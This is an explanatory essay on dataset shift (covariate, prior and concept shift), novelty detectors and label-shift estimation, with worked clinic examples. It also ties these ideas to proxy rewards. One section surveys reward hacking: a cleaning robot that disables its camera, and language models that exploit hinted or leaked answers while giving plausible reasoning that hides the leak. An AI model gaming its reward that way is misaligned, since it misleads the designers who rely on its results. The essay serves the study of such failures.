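# Covariate, prior and concept shift, and what they say about failing proxy rewards

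## Inputs, labels, rewards and novelty detectors

Dataset shift is any difference between the data used to build a machine-learning system and the data it receives in use. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's mail may have to sort this year's, or a model trained on one hospital's scans may be used in another hospital with newer scanners. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found six other names for it, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points", and recommended "dataset shift" to replace them. They classified shifts by whether the change is in the inputs (covariate shift), the frequencies of the classes (prior probability shift), or the relation between input and class (concept shift).

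Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, has a problem that seems related to these. A designer trains an agent on a reward that stands in for what the designer wants. At first, the reward and the agent's success at what the designer wants rise together, but later they diverge. We might describe this as a shift in the relation between the two, and hope that software for detecting shift would raise an alarm. Checking either idea requires a little probability, a basic understanding of what such software computes, and a precise definition of "reward".

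### One table, two factorisations

A classification problem has an input x, which is whatever measurements are available, and a label y, which is the thing to predict. Suppose a clinic notes whether each of 200 patients has a fever (x) and whether a laboratory test later finds an infection (y). The counts are invented:

| | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 30 | 20 | 50 |
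| No fever | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Dividing the four inner cells by 200 gives the joint distribution P(x,y), the probability of each combination. Fever together with infection has probability 30/200, or 0.15. Dividing the totals at the edges by 200 gives the marginal distributions P(x) and P(y), which each describe one variable alone. The probability of fever is 0.25, and the probability of infection is 0.20. A conditional distribution uses only the counts in a single row or column. Of the 50 patients with a fever, 30 have an infection, so P(infected | fever) is 0.6. Of the 40 patients with an infection, 30 have a fever, so P(fever | infected) is 0.75.

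There are two ways to rebuild the joint distribution from these pieces:

- P(y|x)P(x), which for the top left cell is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15
- P(x|y)P(y), which for the same cell is 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15

The joint distribution can always be written as either P(y|x)P(x) or P(x|y)P(y). The choice matters when the distribution changes, because a change often affects one factor and not the other. Moreno-Torres and colleagues base the choice on cause and effect. In credit card fraud, they argue, the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so P(y|x)P(x) is the natural form. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so the natural form is P(x|y)P(y). An epidemic raises P(y), the proportion of patients who have the disease, but infected people may run fevers about as often as before.

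Formally, dataset shift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y differs between training and deployment. In deployment, the labels tend to arrive late or never. A clinic, for example, can take a patient's temperature at the door but must wait days for the laboratory result. Much of the software for monitoring deployed models therefore uses x alone.

### What a novelty detector computes

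A novelty detector is a program that raises an alarm when inputs look unlike the training data. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) list five closely related problems of this sort: anomaly detection, novelty detection, open set recognition, outlier detection and out-of-distribution detection. They complain that the five developed in isolation and that their definitions differ subtly enough to confuse practitioners. Detectors for all five work in much the same way, by computing a number from the input, called the score, and comparing it with a threshold.

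A simple and influential novelty score comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). An image classifier usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities over the known classes. The score is the largest of those probabilities, and a low value is treated as a sign of novelty. The value itself is a poor guide to how confident to be in the classifier's answer. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed pure random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it still assigned 91 percent probability to its chosen digit. But real digits mostly scored higher than the noise, and a detector only needs familiar inputs to score higher than novel ones.

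Each threshold has a false-alarm rate, which is the share of familiar inputs it flags as novel, and a detection rate, or statistical power, which is the share of novel inputs it flags. Suppose three familiar inputs have novelty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and three novel ones have scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.6 flags two of the novel inputs and none of the familiar ones. Lowering it to 0.3 flags all three novel inputs, but also one of the three familiar inputs.

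To compare detectors without picking a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, the AUROC. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. The toy example has nine such pairs, and the novel input scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

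A detector whose scores have the same distribution on familiar and novel inputs has an area under the ROC curve of 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Its power equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold. If it raises an alarm on 5 percent of familiar inputs, it also raises one on 5 percent of novel inputs, so an alarm is no evidence that an input is novel.

In practice, how well a novelty detector works depends heavily on how different the new data is. Hendrycks and Gimpel's score had an AUROC of 0.95 at telling small photographs of ten familiar classes from photographs of general scenes. For a part-of-speech tagger for newswire, the AUROC was only 0.61 at picking out words from weblogs, which are close to newswire in style.

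Another limitation of AUROC, which Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, is that it doesn't reflect how rare novel inputs are. If a detector flags 95 percent of novel inputs and 5 percent of the others, and one input in a thousand is novel, then out of 100,000 inputs it catches 95 of the 100 novel ones and raises 4,995 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in fifty is correct.

### One input or a whole batch

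The softmax score applies to one input at a time, which works well for a photograph of something that was not in the classifier's training data. It works badly when each input is ordinary but the mixture of inputs has changed. If the share of the clinic's patients with a fever rises from a quarter to half this month, no single patient looks unusual, because the training data included many people with fevers. But in a group of a hundred patients, 50 fevers instead of the expected 25 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

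Shift can be detected by comparing a batch of deployment inputs with the training data. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) does this with a two-sample test, whose null hypothesis is that the training and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, p(x) = q(x). The procedure first reduces each image to a few numbers. In their experiments, the best way to do this was to run the image through a classifier already trained on the original task. The procedure then measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If a gap at least that large would occur less than 5 percent of the time without any shift, the test reports a shift. This 5 percent is the false-alarm rate, which is fixed in advance. Rabanser and colleagues tried batches of 10 to 10,000 examples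 to see how much power the test has at that rate for each batch size.

A batch test cannot classify individual inputs. Rabanser and colleagues say that their method cannot decide whether a given sample is in or out of distribution, and that with a single test example the problem becomes anomaly detection again. Single-input scores can, however, be turned into a batch test. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, did this by scoring every input in a recent window and comparing the average with the average for training data. They found that the single-input scores fast enough to compute for this purpose could still miss changes that show up only across a population.

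Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and applied them to others with matching classes. In one such transfer, the accuracy of a small network fell from 98 to 84 percent. Six single-image detectors had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. A threshold low enough to catch 95 percent of the shifted images would also have flagged 83 to 88 percent of the familiar ones, which is close to useless. Tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images generally had higher detection rates as the window grew, and one of them did consistently well even at 16. A detection rate on shifted windows and an AUROC are different quantities, so these figures don't allow a clean comparison between the two approaches. The timings Almansour and Tonguz report also leave out the wait for a window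 to fill.

All of these methods are input-only detectors. They use deployment inputs, or things computed from those inputs such as softmax probabilities and a network's internal features, but no deployment labels. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that without labels they cannot directly compute the model's error on the new data to determine whether a shift is harmful.

### Proxy rewards and the cleaning robot

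In reinforcement learning, a state is the situation the agent is in. In each state the agent takes an action, which leads with some probability to a next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and training searches for policies that collect more reward over time, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less.

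A policy also affects which states come up. An image classifier's answers generally don't affect which photographs it receives, but a robot that turns left will see what is on the left. Changing the policy therefore changes the distribution over states and actions.

The proxy reward is the reward a designer writes down. The intended value, which most papers call the true reward, is how good an outcome is by the designer's real aim. Training uses only the proxy reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the policy optimises "the reward actually implemented, not the intent imagined by the designer", and one of its examples is a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task. Training on the proxy can lead to reward hacking, where the policy does well by the proxy reward and badly by the intended value.

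In one language-model training set-up in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), some multiple-choice questions come with a hint. On those questions the proxy reward is 1 for the hinted answer and 0 for anything else, while the true reward is always 1 for the correct answer. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) disguised the correct answers to mathematics problems as problem numbers. Training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated. A model could produce plausible working that ended at the leaked answer without mentioning the leak.

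Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. In their example, a house has three rooms that are equally worth cleaning. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because no choice of rooms reverses the order. However, Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies may act at random, a pair is unhackable only if the two functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. Nearly every realistic proxy is therefore hackable by this definition, which makes it more useful as a general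 warning than for diagnosing particular proxies.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a looser criterion, under which hacking occurs if the proxy greatly exceeds the true reward for some state and action. This is easy to apply where both rewards are known, but it depends on their scale. In a task that never ends, adding a large constant to the proxy would meet the criterion for every state and action without changing which policy is optimal.

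The most useful definition of reward hacking for questions about shift is probably the one in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024). It starts from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, and requires the proxy and the true reward to correlate over the states and actions that policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy achieved. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true aim is short commutes. The two correlate under typical human driving but no longer do under a policy optimised for speed. Somebody has to choose the base policy, but the definition then specifies two distributions, one before optimisation and one after.

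The main example is a cleaning robot adapted from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The robot earns reward when its camera detects no dirt, while its designer wants the dirt gone. The proxy reward and the intended value agree as long as the robot gets a dirt-free image by cleaning. But Amodei and colleagues note that such a robot might instead shut off its camera or cover the mess with something it can't see through.

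"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" separates reward hacking from distributional shift. Reward hacking comes from a wrong objective and would cause harm even with perfect learning and infinite data, while distributional shift can cause a system with the right objective to fail. Yet the paper lists Goodhart's law as one source of reward hacking, where a measure that correlates well with success stops doing so under strong optimisation. This resembles dataset shift, since a correlation holds in one set of circumstances and fails in another. If the cleaning robot's camera image is the input and the absence of dirt is the label, we can ask which kind of shift occurs when the proxy reward stops tracking the intended value, and whether a novelty detector could detect it.

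## Covariate shift and prior shift

Suppose half of the clinic's patients this month have a fever, compared with a quarter in the training data. The laboratory results aren't back yet, and the clinic wants to know how many of these patients are infected. The answer depends on what has stayed the same since training.

If the infection rates among patients with and without a fever are the same as before, then 60 percent of patients with a fever are infected, as are 1 in 15 of the others. Since half of all patients now have a fever, 33 percent are infected overall. If instead the fever rates among infected and uninfected patients are the same as before, then three quarters of infected patients have a fever, as do one in eight uninfected patients. Half of all patients can then have a fever only if 60 percent are infected, because 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.5.

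The 33 percent figure assumes covariate shift, where P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. The 60 percent figure assumes prior shift, where P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same.

| | Training data | This month, if covariate shift | This month, if prior shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a fever | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Infected, among those with a fever | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Infected, among those without | 7% | 7% | 30% |
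| Fever, among the infected | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| Fever, among the uninfected | 13% | 30% | 13% |
| Share infected | 20% | 33% | 60% |

### The names and the causal condition

"Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable. The term "covariate shift" comes from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Shimodaira had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where the inputs a researcher observes are distributed differently from those in the whole population. The "prior" in "prior shift" is the probability of a class before anyone looks at the input. Amos Storkey used the full name, "prior probability shift", for one of the six kinds of shift he described in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009). Many later papers call it label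 shift.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected definitions of covariate shift and found that some contradicted each other. One even required P(y|x) to change. Their own definitions hold P(y|x) fixed for covariate shift and P(x|y) fixed for prior shift. They also restrict covariate shift to problems where x causes y, and prior shift to problems where y causes x.

The covariate shift assumption rests on the idea that changing a cause usually doesn't change how it produces its effect. If people start shopping differently, some spending patterns become more common, but the same patterns still amount to fraud. In an epidemic, by contrast, P(infected | fever) rises, so covariate shift would be the wrong model.

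The direction of causation is a good guide to which shift to expect, but it's too strict as part of a definition. Suppose there is no epidemic, and the clinic has started telling people without a fever to stay at home. Infection still causes fever, so y causes x, but 60 percent of the patients who arrive with a fever are infected, as before, and only P(x) has changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues themselves say, in their discussion of biased sampling, that selecting people by x alone can produce covariate shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the direction of causation to judge which shift to expect, but define both shifts by the equations alone.

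The closing summary of the paper by Moreno-Torres and colleagues mistakenly describes prior shift as a change in P(y) with P(y|x) fixed, which contradicts the paper's formal definition. If P(y|x) is fixed, P(y) can change only because P(x) has changed, which is covariate shift.

### Importance weighting

Training usually minimises the average loss on the training data, where the loss L(x,y) is the penalty for the model's prediction on input x when the true label is y. Under covariate shift, we would rather minimise the average loss in deployment, which is

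Σ P_test(x) P(y|x) L(x,y),

where the sum runs over all combinations of x and y. Multiplying and dividing by P_train(x) gives

Σ [P_test(x) / P_train(x)] × P_train(x) P(y|x) L(x,y).

Under covariate shift, P(y|x) is the same function in training and deployment, so it needs no subscript. The joint distribution is then P_train(x)P(y|x) in training and P_test(x)P(y|x) in deployment. The average loss in deployment therefore equals the average loss over the training data with each example weighted by P_test(x)/P_train(x), the importance weight.

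In the clinic, the weight is 0.5/0.25 = 2 for patients with a fever and 0.5/0.75 = 2/3 for the others. The training data has 30 infected patients with a fever and 10 without. After weighting they count as 60 and 6.7 patients out of 200, which gives the 33 percent in the table.

Computing the weights requires no deployment labels. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online deep learning textbook, recommends training a second classifier to tell deployment inputs from training inputs. If there are equal numbers of each, an input's importance weight is the odds that it comes from deployment. For example, 25 of 100 training patients and 50 of 100 patients from this month have a fever, so the odds for a patient with a fever are 2 to 1, which gives a weight of 2.

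### When the weights help

Storkey's chapter argues that covariate shift needs no correction if the model of P(y|x) is correct. Tian (2024) gives a short proof in *Lecture 3* for models trained by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. For any single input, the expected log-probability of the label is highest when the model's P(y|x) equals the true one. If one setting of the parameters achieves this at every input, it is the best setting for any mixture of inputs, so it remains the best when P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not.

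A model that is too simple has no parameter setting that matches the true relationship at every input. Storkey's example is a straight line fitted to a curve, where the training inputs determine which parts of the curve the line fits closely.

For example, suppose the curve is y = x² and the only inputs are 0, 1 and 2. Their frequencies are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in training, and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 in deployment. The least-squares line for the training data is about y = 1.64x − 0.18, and its mean squared error in deployment is 0.50. The importance weights are 0.2, 1 and 5, and refitting with them gives about y = 2.36x − 0.91, which reduces the deployment error to 0.18. The new line is a better compromise for the deployment inputs but not a better description of the curve in general, since its error on the training data is 0.50. A model with an x² term would fit all three points exactly, with or without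 weights.

Shimodaira proved that when the model is too simple and the sample is large, the ratio P_test(x)/P_train(x) is the optimal weight. With less data, variance also matters. In a later chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Kanamori and Shimodaira point out that weighting removes the bias but tends to increase the variance, so the fitted model depends more on which examples happened to be in the sample. In the example above, a tenth of the training examples carry half the total weight. An average over 1,000 examples weighted this way is roughly as noisy as an unweighted average over 340. Kanamori and Shimodaira offer a criterion for balancing bias against variance.

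Covariate shift can also lower a classifier's accuracy even when the classifier already uses the best possible rule for the new inputs. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the training inputs come from two bell curves with variance 0.5, centred at −2 and 2. The probability that y = 1 rises steeply from near 0 to near 1 around x = 0. In deployment the centres move to −1 and 1, while P(y|x) stays the same. The best rule is still to predict 1 whenever x is above 0, but many more inputs now fall in the uncertain region around 0, so the lowest achievable error rate rises from about 0.5 percent to about 6 percent.

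Their second example belongs with concept shift because it changes what one class looks like, though they use it to show covariate shift moving the best boundary. The training inputs of the two classes are centred at −1.5 and 1.5, and in deployment the upper centre moves to 0.5. With equally common classes, the best boundary moves from 0 to −0.5, which changes the best prediction at x = −0.2. The best prediction at each x depends only on P(y|x), so P(y|x) must have changed at that point, and covariate shift leaves P(y|x) unchanged.

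### Inputs outside the training data

The importance weight divides by P_train(x). If an input occurs in deployment but never in training, its weight would be infinite, and there is no training example to apply it to.

Suppose the models in the curve example have to predict at a new input, x = 3, where the true value is 9. The original line predicts 4.7 and the reweighted line predicts 6.2. The model with an x² term predicts 9, but the cubic x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2) passes through the same three training points and predicts 15. Storkey's argument that a correct model needs no correction therefore applies only if the model is correct at the new inputs, and the training data can't confirm that.

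Inputs that were merely rare in training cause a milder version of the same problem. Their weights are finite but can be so large that a few examples dominate the fit. *Environment and Distribution Shift* suggests capping the weights at a constant. This makes the fit more stable, but the weighted average no longer equals the average loss in deployment.

The same chapter describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease mostly affecting older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used university students as its healthy group. The chapter calls this extreme covariate shift and says conventional methods were unlikely to correct it. It is right about the methods, but this doesn't seem to be covariate shift, because P(y|x) changes too. In the company's data, blood typical of an older man nearly always came from a sick person, while in real use much of it would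 come from healthy men. Weights that depend only on x can't correct this, because they leave P(y|x) unchanged.

### Prior shift

Prior shift often results from how researchers collect data. In a case-control study, they might recruit as many people with a disease as without it, even though few people in the population have it. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use this example to explain why a classifier's probabilities can be wrong in the real world even if it learned the training data perfectly.

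The correction follows from Bayes' rule, by which P(x|y) = P(y|x)P(x)/P(y). Under prior shift P(x|y) is the same in training and deployment, so

P_test(y|x) P_test(x) / P_test(y) = P_train(y|x) P_train(x) / P_train(y).

Solving for P_test(y|x) gives

P_test(y|x) = P_train(y|x) × [P_test(y) / P_train(y)] × [P_train(x) / P_test(x)].

The last factor doesn't depend on y. We can leave it out and rescale the results so that the probabilities of the classes add up to 1:

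P_test(y|x) ∝ P_train(y|x) × P_test(y) / P_train(y).

In the clinic's training data, a patient with a fever had a 0.6 chance of infection. If the share of infected patients rises from 20 to 60 percent, we multiply 0.6 by 3 to get 1.8. The share of uninfected patients falls from 80 to 40 percent, so we multiply the 0.4 chance of no infection by 0.5 to get 0.2. Dividing 1.8 by the sum of the two results, 2.0, gives the new chance of infection, 0.9, as in the table.

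Under prior shift, the best prediction for an input can change even though the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate this with two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with variance 0.5, centred at −1.5 for class 0 and 1.5 for class 1. In training the classes are equally common, and the best boundary is at 0. In deployment, 80 percent of inputs belong to class 1. The log of the ratio of class 1's density to class 0's is 6x, so the log-odds of class 1 in deployment are 6x + ln(0.8/0.2), or about 6x + 1.39. They equal zero at the new boundary, x ≈ −0.23.

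At x = −0.1, the probability of class 1 rises from 35 to 69 percent, so the best prediction changes to class 1. Moving the boundary only lowers the overall error rate from 1.7 to 1.3 percent, because the classes barely overlap. With more overlap, more inputs would lie near the boundary, and the correction would help more. If the input fully determines the label, the correction does nothing, since it leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged. As *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes, such a case can count as both covariate shift and prior shift.

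### Finding the new class frequencies without labels

The correction requires P_test(y), which is unknown when the deployment labels are missing. Under prior shift, however, the unlabelled inputs contain enough information to estimate it.

Lipton and colleagues imagine a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1 percent of patients have pneumonia, and for months the model flags about 0.1 percent of new patients. In January it flags 5 percent. The true rate of pneumonia may well be higher than that, because the model was trained on data in which pneumonia was very rare. Suppose it detects half of all cases and wrongly flags 0.05 percent of healthy patients, which is consistent with the initial rate of 0.1 percent. If it then flags 5 percent of patients, about 10 percent have pneumonia.

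This kind of calculation works because a classifier's prediction ŷ depends on the label only through the input. If P(x|y) stays the same, so does P(ŷ|y), the rate at which the classifier gives each answer for each true class. A table of these rates is called a confusion matrix, and we can estimate it from labelled data held back from training. In deployment,

P_test(ŷ) = Σ P_train(ŷ|y) P_test(y),

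with the sum over classes y. The left side is just how often the classifier gives each answer, so this is a set of linear equations in which only the class frequencies are unknown.

If a classifier is right 90 percent of the time on each class and predicts "positive" for 66 percent of deployment inputs, the true share of positives, π, satisfies 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.66, so π = 0.56/0.8 = 0.70. The 66 percent figure is too low because the classifier labels more positives as negative than negatives as positive.

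Lipton and colleagues prove that with enough data this method gives the right answer under three conditions:

- P(x|y) is the same in training and deployment.
- Every class that occurs in deployment also occurs in training.
- The confusion matrix is invertible, which for two classes means that the classifier predicts "positive" more often for one class than for the other.

The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, and its probabilities don't have to be realistic, but a poor classifier makes the estimate more sensitive to small errors. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that inverting the matrix can amplify small errors in it. If the 90 percent classifier detects 90 percent of positives but we think it detects 89, the estimate of π moves from 0.70 to 0.71. For a classifier that is right only 55 percent of the time, the same one-point mistake moves the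 estimate to 0.78.

The equations can also give an impossible value of π. If the 90 percent classifier predicted "positive" for 95 percent of inputs, π would be 1.06. In a large sample, that would show that prior shift alone is not the explanation. But any rate of positive predictions between 10 and 90 percent gives a π between 0 and 1, whether or not the assumption of prior shift is true.

Using a confusion matrix in this way is much older than deep learning. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a version in 1966, and Saerens and colleagues describe it as the standard procedure. Their own alternative uses expectation–maximisation, or EM, a general method for fitting models with missing data. It starts by assuming that the class frequencies haven't changed. It then repeats two steps:

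1. Correct the classifier's probabilities for every deployment input, using the current estimate of the class frequencies.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over all inputs to get a new estimate.

For the clinic, the estimated share of infected patients starts at 20 percent, rises to 33, 44, 50 and 54 percent over the first four updates, and approaches 60 percent with further updates. The first update averages the original probabilities without correcting them, so it gives 33 percent, the answer under covariate shift. The later updates use the assumption that P(x|y) is fixed.

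Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on three medical datasets, training neural networks on equal numbers from both classes and testing them on data where one class made up 20 percent. For diabetes, EM estimated 24.8 percent and the confusion matrix 31.3 percent. Correcting with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 67.4 to 76.3 percent, while the true frequencies would have given 78.3 percent. The gain was similar for liver disorders and under one point for breast cancer, where the network was already right 91 percent of the time. In a test on artificial data where the frequencies hadn't changed, correcting the network made it very slightly worse. They therefore recommend first using a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the new frequencies explain the inputs significantly better than the old ones.

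EM was usually more accurate in these experiments, but it needs the classifier's probabilities to be roughly right. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) reports that earlier work found this sort of maximum-likelihood estimation less accurate than the confusion-matrix method when applied naively. That isn't too surprising, since a network can assign 91 percent probability to a digit when its input is pure noise.

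Lipton and colleagues also use their method to test for shift. Under their three conditions, the class frequencies have changed if and only if the frequencies of the classifier's predictions have changed. The test can therefore compare predictions, which are far simpler than images. On handwritten digits, it detected shift more reliably than comparing the images directly, and almost as reliably as comparing the true labels.

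### When both shifts happen together

An epidemic might start in the same month that the clinic tells people without a fever to stay at home. Then neither P(y|x) nor P(x|y) stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention cases where both factors of the joint distribution change, but consider them impossible to solve for now. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, analyses a more limited class of such cases, in which

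P_test(x,y) = P_train(x,y) × a(x) × b(y)

for some function a of the input and some function b of the label. This is factorizable joint shift. If b is constant, it reduces to covariate shift, and if a is constant, to prior shift. Any covariate shift followed by a prior shift has this form, as does the reverse order, and every factorizable joint shift can be split into two such steps.

Suppose b is twice as large for the clinic's infected patients as for its uninfected ones. We can read this as an epidemic that raises the share of infected patients from a fifth to a third, which alone would raise the share with a fever to a third. The clinic then turns away enough people without a fever to bring the share with a fever up to half. Of the remaining patients, 75 percent of those with a fever and 12.5 percent of those without one are infected, for an overall infection rate of 44 percent.

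Half of the patients have a fever, as in the table, but the infection rate is 44 percent rather than 33 or 60. We can choose any positive values for b and then choose a so that exactly half of the patients have a fever. Making b very small for infected patients brings the infection rate close to 0, and making it very large brings it close to 100 percent. Every rate in between fits the observed inputs equally well, so we could not determine the infection rate even if we knew P_test(x) perfectly.

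To narrow down the solutions, Tasche considers requiring b(y) to equal P_test(y)/P_train(y), as it does under prior shift. In the clinic, this forces a to be constant, so the only solution left is pure prior shift with 60 percent infected. But the constraint is an extra assumption, and the inputs provide no evidence for it.

Sometimes even assuming pure prior shift isn't enough to determine the new label distribution. Tasche gives an example where the label can be any real number and the input has only two values, one of which rises in frequency from about 16 to 40 percent. He ran a generalised form of EM from three different starting points. All three runs reproduced the 40 percent almost exactly but ended with visibly different label distributions, because the frequencies of two input values provide too little information to determine a distribution over infinitely many label values. Each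 of the three also differed from the label distribution obtained by assuming covariate shift.

Telling covariate shift from prior shift requires either knowledge of how the data came about or some deployment labels. In *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022) use labelled samples from both datasets to measure the total difference between the joint distributions. They split this difference into parts due to P(x) and P(y|x), or into parts due to P(y) and P(x|y). The P(y|x) part is zero under covariate shift, and the P(x|y) part is zero under prior shift. For the clinic, laboratory results from a few dozen of this month's patients with a fever would be enough to tell pure covariate shift, where 60 percent of them would be infected, from pure prior shift, where 90 percent would be.

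## Concept shift, where the input–label relation changes

Suppose the clinic's laboratory raises the amount of virus required to count as an infection. A quarter of the patients have a fever, as in the training data, but only 40 percent of those now test positive, down from 60 percent. The corrections for covariate shift and prior shift don't help. The importance weights are all 1, because P(x) hasn't changed. Estimating the class frequencies from the inputs gives 20 percent infected, as before, while the laboratory now reports 15 percent.

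This is concept shift, a change in the relation between input and label. The clinic's case is pure concept shift because P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same.

### Hidden contexts

In machine-learning research of the 1980s and 1990s, a "concept" was a category that a program had to learn from examples. Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, studied programs that receive examples one at a time, predict the class of each, and then immediately get the right answer. They pointed out that a concept may depend on a hidden context, meaning circumstances that affect the answer but don't appear in the examples. For instance, the temperatures that count as mild are lower in Siberia than in Central Africa. A change in the hidden context can change the concept. Researchers already called this concept drift.

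Their practical example was a program that moved work from overloaded computers to underloaded ones. Whether a computer was overloaded depended on its mix of jobs, including how often they used the disk and how much memory they needed. But the program had only the lengths of the processor and disk queues, and the same queue lengths could indicate an overload under one mix of jobs but not under another.

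Widmer and Kubat's algorithms learned only from a window of recent examples. A short window may hold too few examples to learn from, while a long one keeps outdated examples after a change. One version therefore shortened its window by a fifth whenever its accuracy was low and falling. In an artificial task where the rule changed twice and a fifth of the training labels were random, a later version's accuracy fell after each change and then recovered to roughly the level the noise allowed. These algorithms need the correct label soon after each prediction.

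### Two definitions

According to Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the 2009 book that introduced the term "dataset shift" didn't mention this kind of shift at all. They renamed it "concept shift", to match the other names, and gave it two definitions:

- P(y|x) changes and P(x) stays the same, in problems where x causes y.
- P(x|y) changes and P(y) stays the same, in problems where y causes x.

Their example uses the first definition and the same training data as their covariate shift example, with inputs clustered around −2 and 2 and the best boundary at 0. In deployment the inputs have the same distribution as before, but class 1 now covers the band between −2 and 2. The old classifier is wrong about half the time because it misclassifies the right half of each cluster.

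The two definitions have different consequences for the inputs. The stricter laboratory fits the first definition's equations, if we set aside the condition on causes. For the second, suppose a new strain of the infection replaces the old one and causes a fever in half of infected patients instead of three quarters. The share of patients who are infected stays at 20 percent, and the fever rate among the uninfected stays at one in eight.

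| | Training data | Stricter laboratory | New strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a fever | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Infected, among those with a fever | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Infected, among those without | 7% | 7% | 13% |
| Fever, among the infected | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| Fever, among the uninfected | 13% | 18% | 13% |
| Share infected | 20% | 15% | 20% |

The new strain lowers the share of patients with a fever from 25 to 20 percent, so the clinic could notice a change before any laboratory results came back. A change in P(x|y) usually changes P(x), because P(x) is the average of P(x|y) over the classes, but changes in different classes can cancel out. If the fever rate among uninfected patients rose from 12.5 to 18.75 percent at the same time, 25 percent of all patients would still have a fever. Under the first definition, P(x) stays the same by assumption.

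### Real and virtual drift

Data stream researchers mostly kept the word "drift". In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) call a change in P(y|x) real drift, whether or not P(x) also changes. They call a change in P(x) alone virtual drift, which is another term for covariate shift. In their example, a program picks out property news for someone looking for a flat. If the news site gets a new editor with a different writing style, the inputs change but the same topics remain relevant. If the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, the articles may stay the same, but those about holiday homes become relevant and those about ordinary houses no longer are.

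These terms are not settled either. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines real drift as a change in P(x|y), and virtual drift as a change in P(x) that leaves P(x|y) alone. This reverses the classification of both shifts in the previous section. When prior shift raised the clinic's infection rate among patients with a fever from 60 to 90 percent, P(y|x) changed and P(x|y) did not, so it was real drift by the first definition and virtual drift by the second. Covariate shift is virtual drift by the first definition and real drift by the second. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, add that some authors reserve "concept shift" for sudden changes and "concept drift" for gradual ones.

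### A new rule or a missing variable

P(y|x) can change for two reasons. One is that people change the rule for assigning labels, as the stricter laboratory did. If doctors lower the blood pressure threshold for hypertension from 140 to 130, a patient at 135 gets a new diagnosis though their health hasn't changed.

The other reason is an omitted variable, which affects the label but is missing from the inputs. Call it u. The probability of a label given x is the sum of the probabilities of that label together with each value of u:

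P(y|x) = Σ P(y,u|x) = Σ P(y|x,u) P(u|x),

where the sums run over the values of u. So P(y|x) is an average of P(y|x,u), weighted by how common each value of u is among cases with input x. If the weights P(u|x) change, the average can change even though every P(y|x,u) stays the same.

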